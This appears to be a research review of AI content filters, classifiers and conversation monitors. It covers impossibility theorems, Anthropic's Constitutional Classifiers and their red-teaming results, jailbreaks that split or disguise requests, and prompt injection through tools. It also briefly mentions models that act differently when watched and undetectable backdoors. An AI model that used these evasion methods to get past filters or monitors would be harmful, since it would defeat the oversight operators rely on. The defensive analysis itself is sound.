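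The theorem states that for every model M with enough variety in its answers, there are another model M′ and another oracle H′ that rates the outputs of M′ as harmful, yet no efficient filter can distinguish these outputs from those of M. In the proof, M′ hides a harmful message in a time-lock puzzle inside an answer that looks ordinary. H′ solves the puzzle and scores the answer by the message inside. On almost all answers from M, H′ gives the same score as the original oracle H.

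The proof therefore changes both the model and the definition of harm. It makes harm depend on a computation that the filter cannot finish, and the oracle can be given as much time as the proof needs. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. The theorem does not apply to such cases, for example a reply that gives clear instructions for making a poison. Their example of harm that is harder to recognise is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

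A filter may have a second to check a reply, while the person who receives it can run a computer for a month to unlock the reply's contents. The revised paper concludes that output filters fail if they have less computing power than is available in the world where people use the answer.

How much this matters depends on what an operator wants to block. In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) likewise leave harm as an abstract condition that an output either meets or violates, and note that institutions could choose different conditions. Sharma and colleagues' rules for Anthropic's classifiers list kinds of content, which a reader can usually recognise from the text. A rule against any advice that eventually hurts someone would come much closer to the oracle.

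A filter could also rewrite a prompt before passing it on, to try to destroy anything hidden in it. Ball and colleagues link this to watermarks, hidden marks that let a developer recognise its model's text even after someone has edited it. If an undetectable watermark survives a certain class of edits, an attacker can use the same technique to mark a prompt. A model that shares the attacker's secret key will detect the mark and produce harmful output despite the edits. A filter limited to those edits must either reject innocent prompts or let the attack through. The result does not cover more drastic rewriting, and no known watermark survives every possible edit.

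### Can judgment be separated from intelligence?

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* argues from these theorems that a system cannot be aligned, meaning reliably consistent with what people want, if a powerful model does the thinking and separate filters decide what is safe. The revised version no longer mentions separating intelligence from judgment in its title or abstract, but it keeps the argument in an appendix.

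The theorem about prompts proves that some model exists for which fast filters fail, and the researchers built that model for the purpose. This result is narrower than what readers might conclude from Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), that every filtered chatbot has a hole someone could find. Marinov and Fitzgerald warn that the theorem does not show that any given deployed model is open to jailbreaks, because M′ is a new and malicious wrapper around M. A model that never learned to recover hidden puzzles from word choices would process the attacker's prompt as the innocent text it appears to be.

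Ball and colleagues give several replies. The revised version adds that an outside body, such as a regulator, may have to filter models whose internals it cannot inspect. Such a filter has to work for any model, so a single counterexample rules out a guarantee. This is a good argument about regulators, but a weaker one for a company that trained both the model and the filter and can study how they behave together.

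Another reply is that weaknesses cryptographers first considered contrived have later led to real thefts. The 2025 paper cites the 2016 attack on Ethereum, a platform for automated contracts, in which a supposedly theoretical flaw cost more than $60 million. The example is a reason to take artificial constructions seriously, but it doesn't show which of them will matter.

Ball and colleagues also point to a 2024 experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, in which some models followed their training objectives in one setting and not in another. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not match their construction exactly. It shows that a model can have a hidden mode of behaviour, which makes M′ more plausible, but none of the models tested was solving puzzles concealed in text.

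Their experiments are less persuasive. Two published guard models, Llama Guard 2 and ShieldGemma, let through 34% and 79% of 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. None of those prompts used time-lock puzzles, so the test shows that these two filters were weak but doesn't show whether better filters of the same size would fail. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) provides more relevant evidence. It reports that a similar gap in computing power already lets attacks past prompt guards in unmodified production systems.

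The claim about judgment also depends on whether a filter as powerful as the model would be useful. The main theorem about prompts does not rule out such a filter, but the researchers argue that it would be pointless, because an operator who trusted it could use it in place of the model, and one who did not would have to align it first. They make the same argument against a 2025 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to guard AI agents with "Scientist AIs", systems that explain the world without pursuing goals of their own.

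But a filter has a narrower job than the model. An operator might trust a system to recognise dangerous chemistry without wanting it to answer customers' questions, and two systems with different training may fail on different prompts. The theorem supports the claim that judgment cannot always require much less computation than intelligence, but it does not show that both have to be in the same system. Ball and colleagues also conclude that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability, which is a stronger claim than a theorem about one filter's running time can support.

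### Undecidable outputs and harmless parts

Two years earlier, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) had reached a similar conclusion through different arguments in *LLM Censorship*. They distinguish semantic filters, which judge what a text means, from syntactic filters, which look for a fixed pattern such as a banned word.

The first argument by Glukhov and colleagues concerns programs. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given property, if the property depends on what the program does and only some programs have it. "Acts as malware" is such a property, so no semantic filter can decide whether it holds for every piece of code that a model might read or write. Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not strictly apply to real computers or to inputs of limited length. They cite virus detection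 as evidence that the problem is also hard in practice.

The next argument does apply to texts of limited length. Suppose a model can apply any reversible code that a user describes, and a coded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden when the recipient can decode it. For any permitted text and any forbidden one, some code turns the forbidden text into the permitted one. The user might have that code, so the filter has to forbid the permitted text too. The same reasoning applies to every permitted text, so the only consistent policies are to forbid every output or to allow every output.

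This argument counts some outputs as harmful even when the model has contributed nothing. For example, if "good morning" is code for a complete poison recipe, the code is useful only to someone who already has the recipe. Glukhov and colleagues recognise that attackers will rarely know in advance which outputs a filter permits, and would have to use a general method such as encryption. They also state that the strict result does not apply to a check that reads inputs and outputs together, as an exchange classifier does.

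Glukhov's argument requires a shared secret, a decoding method that the user has and the filter lacks. Ball and colleagues remove this requirement by using a time-lock puzzle, where everyone can know the method and only the available time differs.

Glukhov and colleagues also analyse split requests, which they call mosaic prompts. Their example is ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. A user can request the program's functions in separate conversations. Each function is harmless alone, so a filter can correctly approve every request and still fail to stop the user from assembling the ransomware.

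Even a filter that permits only two different replies can leak a forbidden text one bit at a time, provided the model can follow the necessary instructions and the input filter allows them. A text of 1,000 characters at eight bits each would take 8,000 conversations, which an operator who counts requests per account would have a good chance of noticing. Splitting a task also requires attackers to know how the parts fit together, and Glukhov and colleagues note that they may not always know this. Someone who asks a model for single letters, for instance, must already know what order to put them in, so the replies give them no new information. Even so, Glukhov and colleagues call defending against mosaic prompts futile in most cases.

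They recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, with access controls and user monitoring, rather than expecting a better classifier to solve it. The most restrictive option they consider allows only prompts and replies from a pre-approved list. The operator could then, in principle, check every combination, but the model would become little more than a lookup table.

### Checks that read the model's internals

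The theorems about fast prompt filters assume that the filter must solve the puzzle itself. A check that reads the main model's internals, such as an activation probe, can use work the model has already done. Once the model has solved the puzzle, the decrypted harmful request exists somewhere in its computation, and a check at that point would not need the time to decrypt it again. The theorems therefore do not apply to such a check, however small it is.

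This is a reason to read a model's internals, but doing so may not work. The check still has to detect the request as the model represents it, and the designer of a malicious model could try to make that representation hard to read. Glukhov and colleagues left internal checks out of their analysis and expected guarantees for them to be hard to establish. A check also cannot find what the model has not computed, so it may miss the harm in a business plan if the model did not predict that harm.

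Ball and colleagues conclude that auditors should have access to a model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how it behaves. Earlier work by one of the team, Goldwasser, with Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir, suggests that such inspection also has limits. They showed how to plant backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) that are as hard to find as modern encryption is to break, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*. The work emphasised relatively simple models, according to SoS-VO's summary of the same article.

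Dutt (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, argues that filters with limited computing power may not remove every harmful output a model can produce, even when they have access to the model's internals. In the experiments, using more computation for filtering reduced the estimated rate of harmful outputs, but the rate levelled off above zero. Measurements of particular filters cannot prove that no better filter exists, and an operator can benefit from a large reduction even if some harmful outputs remain.

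## Output classifiers, with and without the request in view

An output classifier examines what the model has written, so it does not have to predict from the request whether harm will follow. This helps less with dual-use requests than with disguised ones, because the reply usually reveals the harmful content a disguise was hiding but gives no new evidence of why a user wants dual-use information.

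### Why the reply adds nothing about purpose

A user has a purpose and writes a request, and the model replies to that request:

purpose → request → reply

The model has no access to the purpose except through the request. A fraudster and a trainee who send the same question therefore have the same chance of getting any particular answer. Probability theorists call such a sequence a Markov chain, and *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) gives the consequence. Two equations express it:

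I(purpose ; reply | request) = 0

I(purpose ; request and reply) = I(purpose ; request)

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The first equation means that the reply adds no information about the purpose once the request is known. The second means that an exchange classifier, which reads both texts, has no more evidence about the purpose than an input classifier.

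Suppose 1,000 people ask which features of a payment make a bank suspicious, and 20 of them are fraudsters. The model gives a detailed answer 80% of the time and a short one otherwise, whoever is asking. On average, 16 fraudsters and 784 honest users get the detailed answer. Fraudsters make up 2% of that group, the same share as among all 1,000 people.

The result holds only if the request includes everything the model used, such as earlier messages, files and stored memory. If the model can read a user's stored memory and the classifier cannot, the reply may contain hints of what is in that memory. Giving the classifier the same memory removes the difference. The user's next message can also contain new evidence, which is a reason to read more of the conversation rather than study the reply more closely.

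A classifier that reads only replies may have less evidence about purpose than one that reads only requests. The total variation distance between what a classifier sees in harmful and harmless cases limits how far its detection rate can exceed its false-positive rate. This distance can shrink, but cannot grow, when a model turns requests into replies. In the earlier example with three bank questions, the distance between harmful and harmless requests was 0.3. Suppose the model answers both the second question, about identity checks, and the third, about moving money unnoticed, with the same general explanation of identity checks. It then gives that explanation to 40% of the harmful requests and 30% of the harmless ones, so the distance between the two sets of replies is only 0.1.

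This loss of evidence does no damage, because the model never explained how to move money unnoticed. An output classifier is suited to recognizing harmful replies rather than malicious users. An operator can also use one to limit what every user receives. For example, a rule might allow a general account of how banks detect fraud but block a list of the exact amounts that trigger a review, even for the trainee.

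### How the model's work helps a small filter

Output checks may still help against disguised requests, because a real filter may be unable to work out from the request what the output will be. For example, a word puzzle may have a string of abuse as its solution, and the filter may be unable to solve it. By the same mathematics, the solution adds no information to the clues, but mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power.

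Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure for observers with limited abilities. Let V be the set of prediction methods an observer can use, T a text, and L the label to predict, here whether the text leads to abuse. The usable information is

I_V(T → L) = H_V(L) − H_V(L | T)

H_V(L) is the lowest average prediction error, in bits, that any method in V can achieve without the text, and H_V(L | T) is the lowest with the text.

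Suppose half of all word puzzles sent to a model have abusive solutions, and a small filter cannot solve any of them. Its best prediction is a 50% chance of abuse whether or not it sees the puzzle, so its error is 1 bit either way and the usable information in the request is zero. Once the model writes out the solution, the filter can recognize abuse every time, so its error falls to zero and the usable information in the reply is 1 bit.

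In an example from Xu and colleagues, an encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with whatever an observer wants to predict, but a person or a machine-learning program can predict far more from the plain text. Decryption creates usable information, and a model that interprets a disguised request does the same for the filter that reads its reply. The filter benefits only if the model replies in plain language and the harm is recognizable from the text, which the theorem about output filters does not assume.

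### Experiments with and without the reply

Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, tested how much the reply adds in practice. They gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models and collected 41,944 prompt-reply pairs. The source collections labeled 53% of the prompts malicious, but only 3.66% of the replies were harmful. Part of the difference arose because some of the malicious prompts were attempts to override a model's instructions rather than requests for dangerous content.

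The outcome also depended heavily on the model. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful reply from at least one model, 159 did so with exactly one model and only 18 with all seven. An input classifier with no information about the model behind it cannot predict these differences.

Mishra and colleagues then trained five classifiers on prompts paired with their replies, and tested each with and without the reply. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes a classifier's precision across all detection rates. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random scoring would give about 0.036 here because about 3.6% of the pairs were harmful.

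| Classifier | Request only | Request and reply |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.052 | 0.885 |
| LAYA | 0.510 | 0.706 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.379 | 0.685 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.444 | 0.683 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.459 | 0.646 |

When the last four classifiers were given only the request, 46% to 49% of the pairs they flagged were harmful, so more than half of their blocks would have stopped a safe exchange. That share, their precision, rose to between 58% and 64% when they were given the reply. Llama Guard had 75% precision and a detection rate of 88%.

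The comparison overstates how much seeing the reply helps, because the classifiers learned from complete exchanges and then had to judge requests alone. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier trained only on requests might do better. This matters most for Llama Guard, whose score without the reply was close to chance. The other four classifiers gained 0.19 to 0.31 from seeing the reply, which is probably a better guide to its benefit. The models that wrote the replies were also small, with at most 27 billion parameters.

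A harmful reply can follow a harmless request. For *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026), trained annotators wrote 1,250 prompts and rated both the prompts and the models' replies for sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm, on a scale from safe to high severity. The reply was less severe than the prompt in 61% of the prompt-reply pairs. It was more severe in 40 pairs (3.2%), and 32 of those began with a prompt rated safe. In such cases, the model added harmful detail that the prompt had not requested.

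An operator who checked replies only after a harmful prompt would have missed all 32 cases. Of these, 29 were at the lowest harmful level, and every reply at the highest level followed a prompt that the annotators had rated harmful. The study therefore gives a reason to check all replies, but no evidence that severe harm often follows innocent requests.

Hu and colleagues also found that replies can be harder to judge than requests. They gave two language models written definitions of the four categories and asked them to rate the same texts. GPT-5 identified 92% of the harmful labels on prompts but only 48% on replies, and its precision fell from 82% to 23%. DeepSeek V3.1 identified 86% on prompts and 32% on replies. Harmful replies were much rarer than harmful prompts. This difference would lower precision even if a model were equally good at judging both, but it would not lower the share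 of harmful labels identified.

GPT-5 made 329 errors on replies, and 233 of them were false alarms. Educational or explanatory passages accounted for 47% of all the errors, and alarming vocabulary for another 43%. A model that explains why something is dangerous has to name it, and even a refusal may repeat the words of the request. Adding a few labeled examples to the graders' instructions did not close the gap.

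The two studies are compatible. In the experiment by Mishra and colleagues, the reply was better evidence of its own harmfulness than the request was. Hu and colleagues show that a general-purpose model given a set of definitions may not use that evidence well. The classifiers in the first study were trained on about 30,000 labeled exchanges, and before this training their precision never exceeded 50%.

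### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

The first Constitutional Classifiers, published by Anthropic in January 2025, paired the input classifier described earlier with a separate output classifier based on the same written rules. To train the output classifier, Sharma and colleagues had a language model without refusal training write harmful and harmless replies to the artificial requests, then removed any accidental refusals. The classifier scores the reply as the model writes it, so an operator can stop a reply before it is finished.

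The output classifier was meant to catch harmful content in plain language, regardless of how the user had obtained it, while the input classifier blocked requests for coded replies.

Anthropic had people attack a prototype to find its weaknesses, a practice called red teaming. It invited 405 participants, about 183 of whom were active, and gave them ten questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A participant could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that worked across the questions. Participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task, with a central estimate of 4,720.

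None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers, though nine did so for more than six questions. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unrestricted model gave, no report succeeded on more than five. One report had seemed to succeed completely, but it had benefited from a fault in the mechanism for stopping replies.

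The highest-scoring reports mostly took advantage of the grading. An automated grader awarded points for technical details that matched a list, so a long, rambling reply could score well without being very useful. Some participants also reworded questions until they sounded innocent, which could make the answers less useful. These weaknesses in the grading probably made the classifiers look worse than they were. But the prototype refused far too much ordinary traffic to be practical, so its success did not show that a usable system could resist the same effort.

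Sharma and colleagues therefore built a second system with smaller classifiers, a more detailed list of harmless topics and thresholds that allowed fewer false alarms. They tested it with automatically generated attacks aimed at chemical-weapons information, including techniques that had not appeared in the training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 14% of the attacks without the classifiers and more than 95% with them. (The 14% in the earlier comparison of input and output classifiers was a success rate for attacks on the prototype, so the two figures are unrelated.)

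The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, which was not a statistically significant increase, according to the announcement by Sharma and colleagues. They also raised the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Refusals were more common for chemistry questions. On 1,000 real conversations about chemistry, the model alone refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers also flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, compared with 1.5% in an easier set. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the smaller ones were too weak at advanced chemistry to identify the questions as harmless.

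In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of the system, which had blocked 95% of generated attacks, by trying to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent roughly 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The task was easier than a real attack because participants learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week.

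### What each classifier contributed

The published results do not include a test of the output classifier alone on the prototype's red-team prompts. Adding it to the input classifier reduced the attack success rate from 2% to 0.5%, so it stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that the input classifier missed. It might also have stopped most of the attacks that the input classifier caught, but nobody can tell from these figures.

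In a separate, more direct comparison, Sharma and colleagues trained input and output classifiers of several sizes and tested them on attack techniques absent from the training data. The output classifiers did better on these unfamiliar attacks than on familiar ones.

Sharma and colleagues give two likely reasons. First, the unfamiliar techniques altered the requests, so the replies may still have resembled those the output classifiers were trained on. Checking replies helps here because an attacker can phrase a request in countless ways but usually wants the same information back. Second, many of the unfamiliar attacks confused the model, and its garbled replies probably looked suspicious. An output classifier would lose this second advantage against attacks that left the model's writing intact.

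### Replies that mislead without the request

An output classifier can also fail when a reply can only be fully understood alongside the request. Suppose a user and a model agree to say "umbrella" when they mean a stolen bank card. A reply about where to sell umbrellas then looks like advice for a shopkeeper, although together with the request it explains how to sell stolen cards. An input classifier might stop the request that set up the code, but that request can look acceptable too, because people also invent code words for games and stories.

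Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that Anthropic's testers used this weakness against the first system. Testers swapped the names of chemicals, and some had the model describe them in metaphors and riddles. Those who scattered a question in fragments could also ask for a disguised reply. A classifier can still learn to recognize some disguises, such as a common text encoding, from the reply alone.

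Missing context can cause false alarms too. A reply containing only a violent threat may be a translation for someone who received the threat and wants to report it to the police. A classifier that also has the request as input can distinguish a translation from an original threat.

An exchange classifier reads the request, then scores the reply in context as the model writes it. Cunningham and colleagues found that attacks using scattered fragments often became detectable once the reply began, because the model started by reassembling the question in a form that resembled a code. Their existing input classifier also worked well when they gave it the reply, so they did not need to train a new one. It probably worked because it had already learned to recognize both harmful content and attempts to hide it.

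### The exchange classifier test

Cunningham and colleagues compared an exchange classifier with a system of separate input and output classifiers. They set both systems' thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Paid testers then tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers.

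| Result | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Testers' queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| Serious vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Serious vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | 1.87 | 0.88 |
| Attacks that worked on all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Average hours to find such an attack | 27 | 100 |
| Share of production traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.038% |
| Relative compute cost of the checks | 100 | 150 |

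Anthropic says the exchange classifier cut successful attempts by more than half. The rates in the table do differ by a factor of 2.1, but they are based on very few vulnerabilities, and the testers sent three times as many queries to the system with separate classifiers.

If the two systems were equally vulnerable, each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have had a chance of 226/921, or 24.5%, of turning up in the exchange classifier's test. That would give an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities for the exchange classifier, compared with the 2 that testers found. The chance of finding two or fewer is

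(0.755)¹⁵ + 15 · (0.245)(0.755)¹⁴ + 105 · (0.245)²(0.755)¹³ ≈ 0.25

Chance alone would therefore produce a difference this large in the exchange classifier's favor about one time in four. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.05 to 2.1, so the data are compatible with an exchange classifier that is anywhere from 20 times as robust to half as robust.

The attacks that worked on all eight questions are even weaker evidence. Four in 695,000 queries is nearly the same rate as one in 226,000, and a split at least this favorable to the exchange classifier would occur by chance about 64% of the time if the true rates were equal. The 100-hour figure is the tester's own estimate for a single attack.

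These calculations also treat each query as an independent attempt. In practice a tester learns from failures, and one good idea can lead to several related attacks, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

The two systems also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the separate classifiers and the newer Claude Opus 4 for the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this affected the comparison much, because earlier work had found that the classifiers mattered more than the model behind them. But a different model could affect the result in either direction. Better trained refusals would make the exchange classifier look stronger, while a greater ability to understand requests in complicated disguises would make it look weaker.

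Later red teaming makes the advantage more credible. Two newer systems built around exchange classifiers, which also used first checks that needed less compute, had six serious vulnerabilities in 767,000 queries. Together, all three exchange systems had eight in 993,000. If they were no better than the separate classifiers, the chance of a result this favorable falls to about 4.5%. But for the newer systems, Anthropic had also changed the underlying classifiers, half of the test questions and the payments to testers, so reading the request and reply together may not explain all of the improvement.

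The strongest argument for an exchange classifier is still that some replies cannot be understood without their requests. The test results are consistent with this, but the test is too small to show how much the change helps. The exchange classifier also made the checks about 50% more expensive, because it used a larger model to read replies than the separate output classifier did.

An operator could also keep a separate output classifier alongside the exchange classifier. An attacker who writes a request to mislead the exchange classifier would still have to get past the output classifier, which doesn't see the request. Cunningham and colleagues mention this option but tested the simpler system.

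### What evasion costs the attacker

Disguising a request and its reply gives the model extra work, which can make its answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA collection. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of the questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the reply. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

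A would-be poisoner with no training in chemistry may be unable to tell which answers are wrong, and errors accumulate in a long project. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of a 50-step process. They assume that a step succeeds 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% with half the detail. They also assume that an attacker gets full detail on 60% of the steps, based on their most successful tester, and partial detail on the rest. The chance of completing all 50 steps is then roughly 100,000 times lower than with an unrestricted model. The actual reduction would be smaller, because real attackers could notice some failures and ask again, which the calculation ignores.

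The loss also varies greatly from one attack to another. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured it by training or instructing models to refuse harmless mathematics and biology questions, then using jailbreaks to get the answers. These questions were used because their answers are easy to check. Some attacks reduced accuracy by as much as 92%, while others that were just as good at overcoming refusals had little effect. More capable models did not lose less accuracy in that study.

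Newer models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 attacks on Anthropic's models with five sets of science questions, mostly in biology. They tried ten ways of prompting for an answer and kept the best result for each attack, as a persistent attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. The strongest known attack against Anthropic's deployed classifiers reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%.

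Much of the difference came from how well the models understood the disguised questions. Nineteen of the attacks used ciphers, and when Zhu and colleagues examined transcripts from three models, the models that decoded the questions more reliably also answered more of them correctly. Claude Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. A strong model has enough capacity left after decoding a question to answer it, whereas a weak one may fail before it understands the question.

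The loss of accuracy also depended on the task and the length of the attack. Across all the models, accuracy fell by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which requires the most reasoning, and by 12% on a test that mainly requires recalling facts. Attacks that added more text to the request generally reduced accuracy more. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a selection of the attacks reduced performance by an average of 40%, even with a version of Opus 4.6 that had no refusal training. Long projects may therefore remain harder to disguise than single questions.

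Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers of the most capable models not count on this loss when arguing that a model is safe to release. The trend also affects output classifiers, which may have caught some earlier attacks because the replies were garbled. A more capable model can write a disguised reply that is accurate and fluent, and a classifier that cannot read the request may not flag it.

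## Monitors that read the whole conversation

An exchange classifier can use a request to interpret the reply, but it needs more context to detect a harmful request that an attacker has split into harmless parts. The replies to those parts are also harmless, so a check that scores one message or one exchange at a time has little to detect, however well its developers trained it.

### How harmless the parts look

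In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) measured this with DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks for AI agents, such as falsifying an audit log or stealing documents. To make the tasks divisible, they sketched 101 attacks by hand as networks of dependent steps, then filled in the steps with ordinary actions such as querying a database or posting a message. A language model divided each finished task into three to nine requests, six on average, so that no single request contained both an action and the details that made it harmful.

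Three guard models then scored every request without seeing the rest of the task. Llama Guard 4 labeled 97.3% of the requests harmless, Granite Guardian 97.0% and Qwen3Guard 96.5%. In a sample of 150 requests, each model's labels matched human judgment at least 94% of the time, so the labels were mostly correct for the requests taken individually.

A small flag rate can add up over several parts. If a guard model flagged each part independently 3% of the time, it would flag at least one part of a six-part task about 17% of the time (1 − 0.97⁶). But Kothamasu and colleagues do not report how often the same models flag honest requests of this kind, so even 17% may not be useful detection.

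Splitting tasks into parts also made the agents less likely to refuse them. Kothamasu and colleagues tested seven models. Six of them refused 88% to 96% of the tasks when given them whole, and completed at most 2.8%. When the same tasks arrived in parts, these models refused at least one part in only 6% to 17% of tasks and completed 43% to 68%. The seventh, Qwen3-Coder-30B, had weaker refusals to begin with, and its completion rate rose from 16% to 32%. Most failures on split tasks came from mistakes in execution rather than refusals. A small model without refusal training completed none of the whole tasks, so an attacker does gain something by using the stronger models.

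The researchers cleared the conversation history between parts to imitate an attacker with several accounts. The results show what happens when nothing connects the parts, but not how well a monitor that could read the full history would have done.

### Rereading the conversation after every request

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2025) proposes a monitor in which a language model rereads all the user's requests each time a new one arrives and estimates the probability that they serve a harmful goal. The monitor halts the conversation once the estimate crosses a threshold. According to Pramod and colleagues, who later rebuilt the monitor, Chen and colleagues tried ten models in this role. A small model given worked examples or told to reason step by step did better than reasoning models, at a fraction of the cost.

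An attacker can respond by mixing unrelated harmless requests with the harmful series. Chen and colleagues found that this made the series harder to recognize. Pramod and colleagues repeated the test by inserting a harmless request into about half of the gaps between the parts of each attack. With Google's Gemma 4 as the monitor, detection rates fell by one to five percentage points. The drop was small, but the test added few harmless requests, and an attacker can send many more.

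Chen and colleagues counted a flag as a success if it came no later than the request that made the harmful goal achievable. A monitor that flagged the first request of an attack received full credit, even if that request contained no sign of the goal.

### The harm window

The benchmark by Pramod and colleagues at the University of Oxford also measures whether a flag comes at a useful time. It contains about 6,200 synthetic records of an agent working with a user and tools such as email and web search. Gemma 4 wrote the agent's side of the split-request records and invented the results of every tool call, so no real system was involved.

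Each harmful record has a harm window. It opens at the first message where the agent commits to an action that is harmful in itself, and closes when the agent makes the tool call that carries out the overall goal. In one example, a user asks for public information about a company, then for an email to its staff that turns out to be a trick to collect their passwords. The agent writes the email at message 14 but doesn't commit to sending it until message 25, when the window opens. The agent then collects passwords and logs in as an employee. The window closes at message 68, when the agent sends the company's financial data to the attacker. A monitor that flags the conversation at message 14 is early, while one that first flags it at message 71 is too late to prevent any of the harm.

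Write t for the position of a monitor's first flag and W for the harm window. The aim is then to make

P(t falls in W | harmful conversation)

as large as possible while keeping

P(any flag | harmless conversation) ≤ 0.1

Pramod and colleagues compared 17 monitor configurations. Fourteen prompted general-purpose models with different instructions and different views of the conversation, and three used guard models. The table gives results for four of the prompted monitors, all running on Gemma 4. "Detected" counts harmful conversations flagged at any point, and "in window" counts only those first flagged inside the harm window.

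| What the monitor reads and rates | Split requests: AUROC | Detected | In window | Injected instructions: AUROC | Detected | In window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's current message; its action | 0.904 | 78% | 33% | 0.921 | 82% | 62% |
| Whole conversation; overall intent | 0.960 | 96% | 17% | 0.521 | no usable threshold | – |
| Whole conversation; agent's current action | 0.952 | 94% | 43% | 0.985 | 99.7% | 95% |
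| Quotes picked from the conversation; overall suspicion | 0.953 | 93% | 50% | 0.990 | 99.5% | 90% |

Reading the whole conversation raised detection of split requests from 78% to 96%. The advantage does not depend on Gemma, since all nine models used as monitors had a higher AUROC, by 0.033 to 0.089, when they rated the intent of the whole conversation instead of single messages.

The 78% looks surprisingly high compared with DecompBench, where guard models detected almost no harm in individual parts. One reason is that the single-message monitor in this benchmark reads the agent's messages rather than the user's, and each message is a new chance to detect the attack. Another is that most of these attacks include a step that is plainly harmful on its own, such as logging in with stolen passwords. In 105 of the 1,164 harmful split-request records, the language model that placed the windows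 found no such step. The detection rates exclude those 105, although they are the purest examples of a split request. The benchmark therefore provides good evidence that history helps with attacks that become visible at some point, but much less evidence about attacks that never do.

Both studies tested Llama Guard 4, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much context helps. The model labeled 97% of the isolated DecompBench requests harmless. When Pramod and colleagues gave it the conversation so far, it detected 83% of the split-request attacks at the 10% false-positive limit. The tasks and thresholds differ, so context is not the only reason for the difference.

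### When the malicious text comes from a tool

The right-hand columns of the table cover a different attack, in which someone hides an instruction in an email or web page and the agent follows it as if the user had written it. A monitor that read the whole conversation and rated its overall intent had an AUROC of 0.521, close to chance.

The benchmark's design explains much of this. Every conversation in this part contains a malicious instruction, including the harmless ones, in which the agent ignores it and finishes the user's task. A monitor that rates the conversation's content is therefore rating the same malicious text in both harmful and harmless conversations. On Gemma 4 it gave the maximum score to 63% of the harmless conversations, so no threshold could bring the false positive rate below 63%. These flags might help an operator who wants to know whether anyone attempted an attack,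 but they cannot show whether the attack worked.

Pramod and colleagues then gave the monitor the same conversations and told it to rate only what the agent was doing at that moment. The AUROC rose to 0.985, and the first flag fell in the harm window in 95% of the attacks. On split requests, the new instruction barely lowered the AUROC. This is an easy improvement for any agent that reads material from strangers, since it requires no new model and no extra text.

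### Why an early flag is a cost

The monitor that rated overall intent detected the most split-request attacks but had the fewest first flags in the window. Nearly all of its mistimed flags came too early, and few flags from any monitor came too late.

Pramod and colleagues argue that an operator either cannot act on an early flag or acts on it wrongly. When the user in the phishing example has only asked for public information about a company, a reviewer who receives an alert has no basis for a decision. If the system ends the conversation automatically, it will also cut off honest users whose work starts the same way, such as a security team preparing an authorized phishing test. The limit on false positives should reduce how often this happens, but only to the extent that the benchmark's harmless conversations resemble those a real operator handles.

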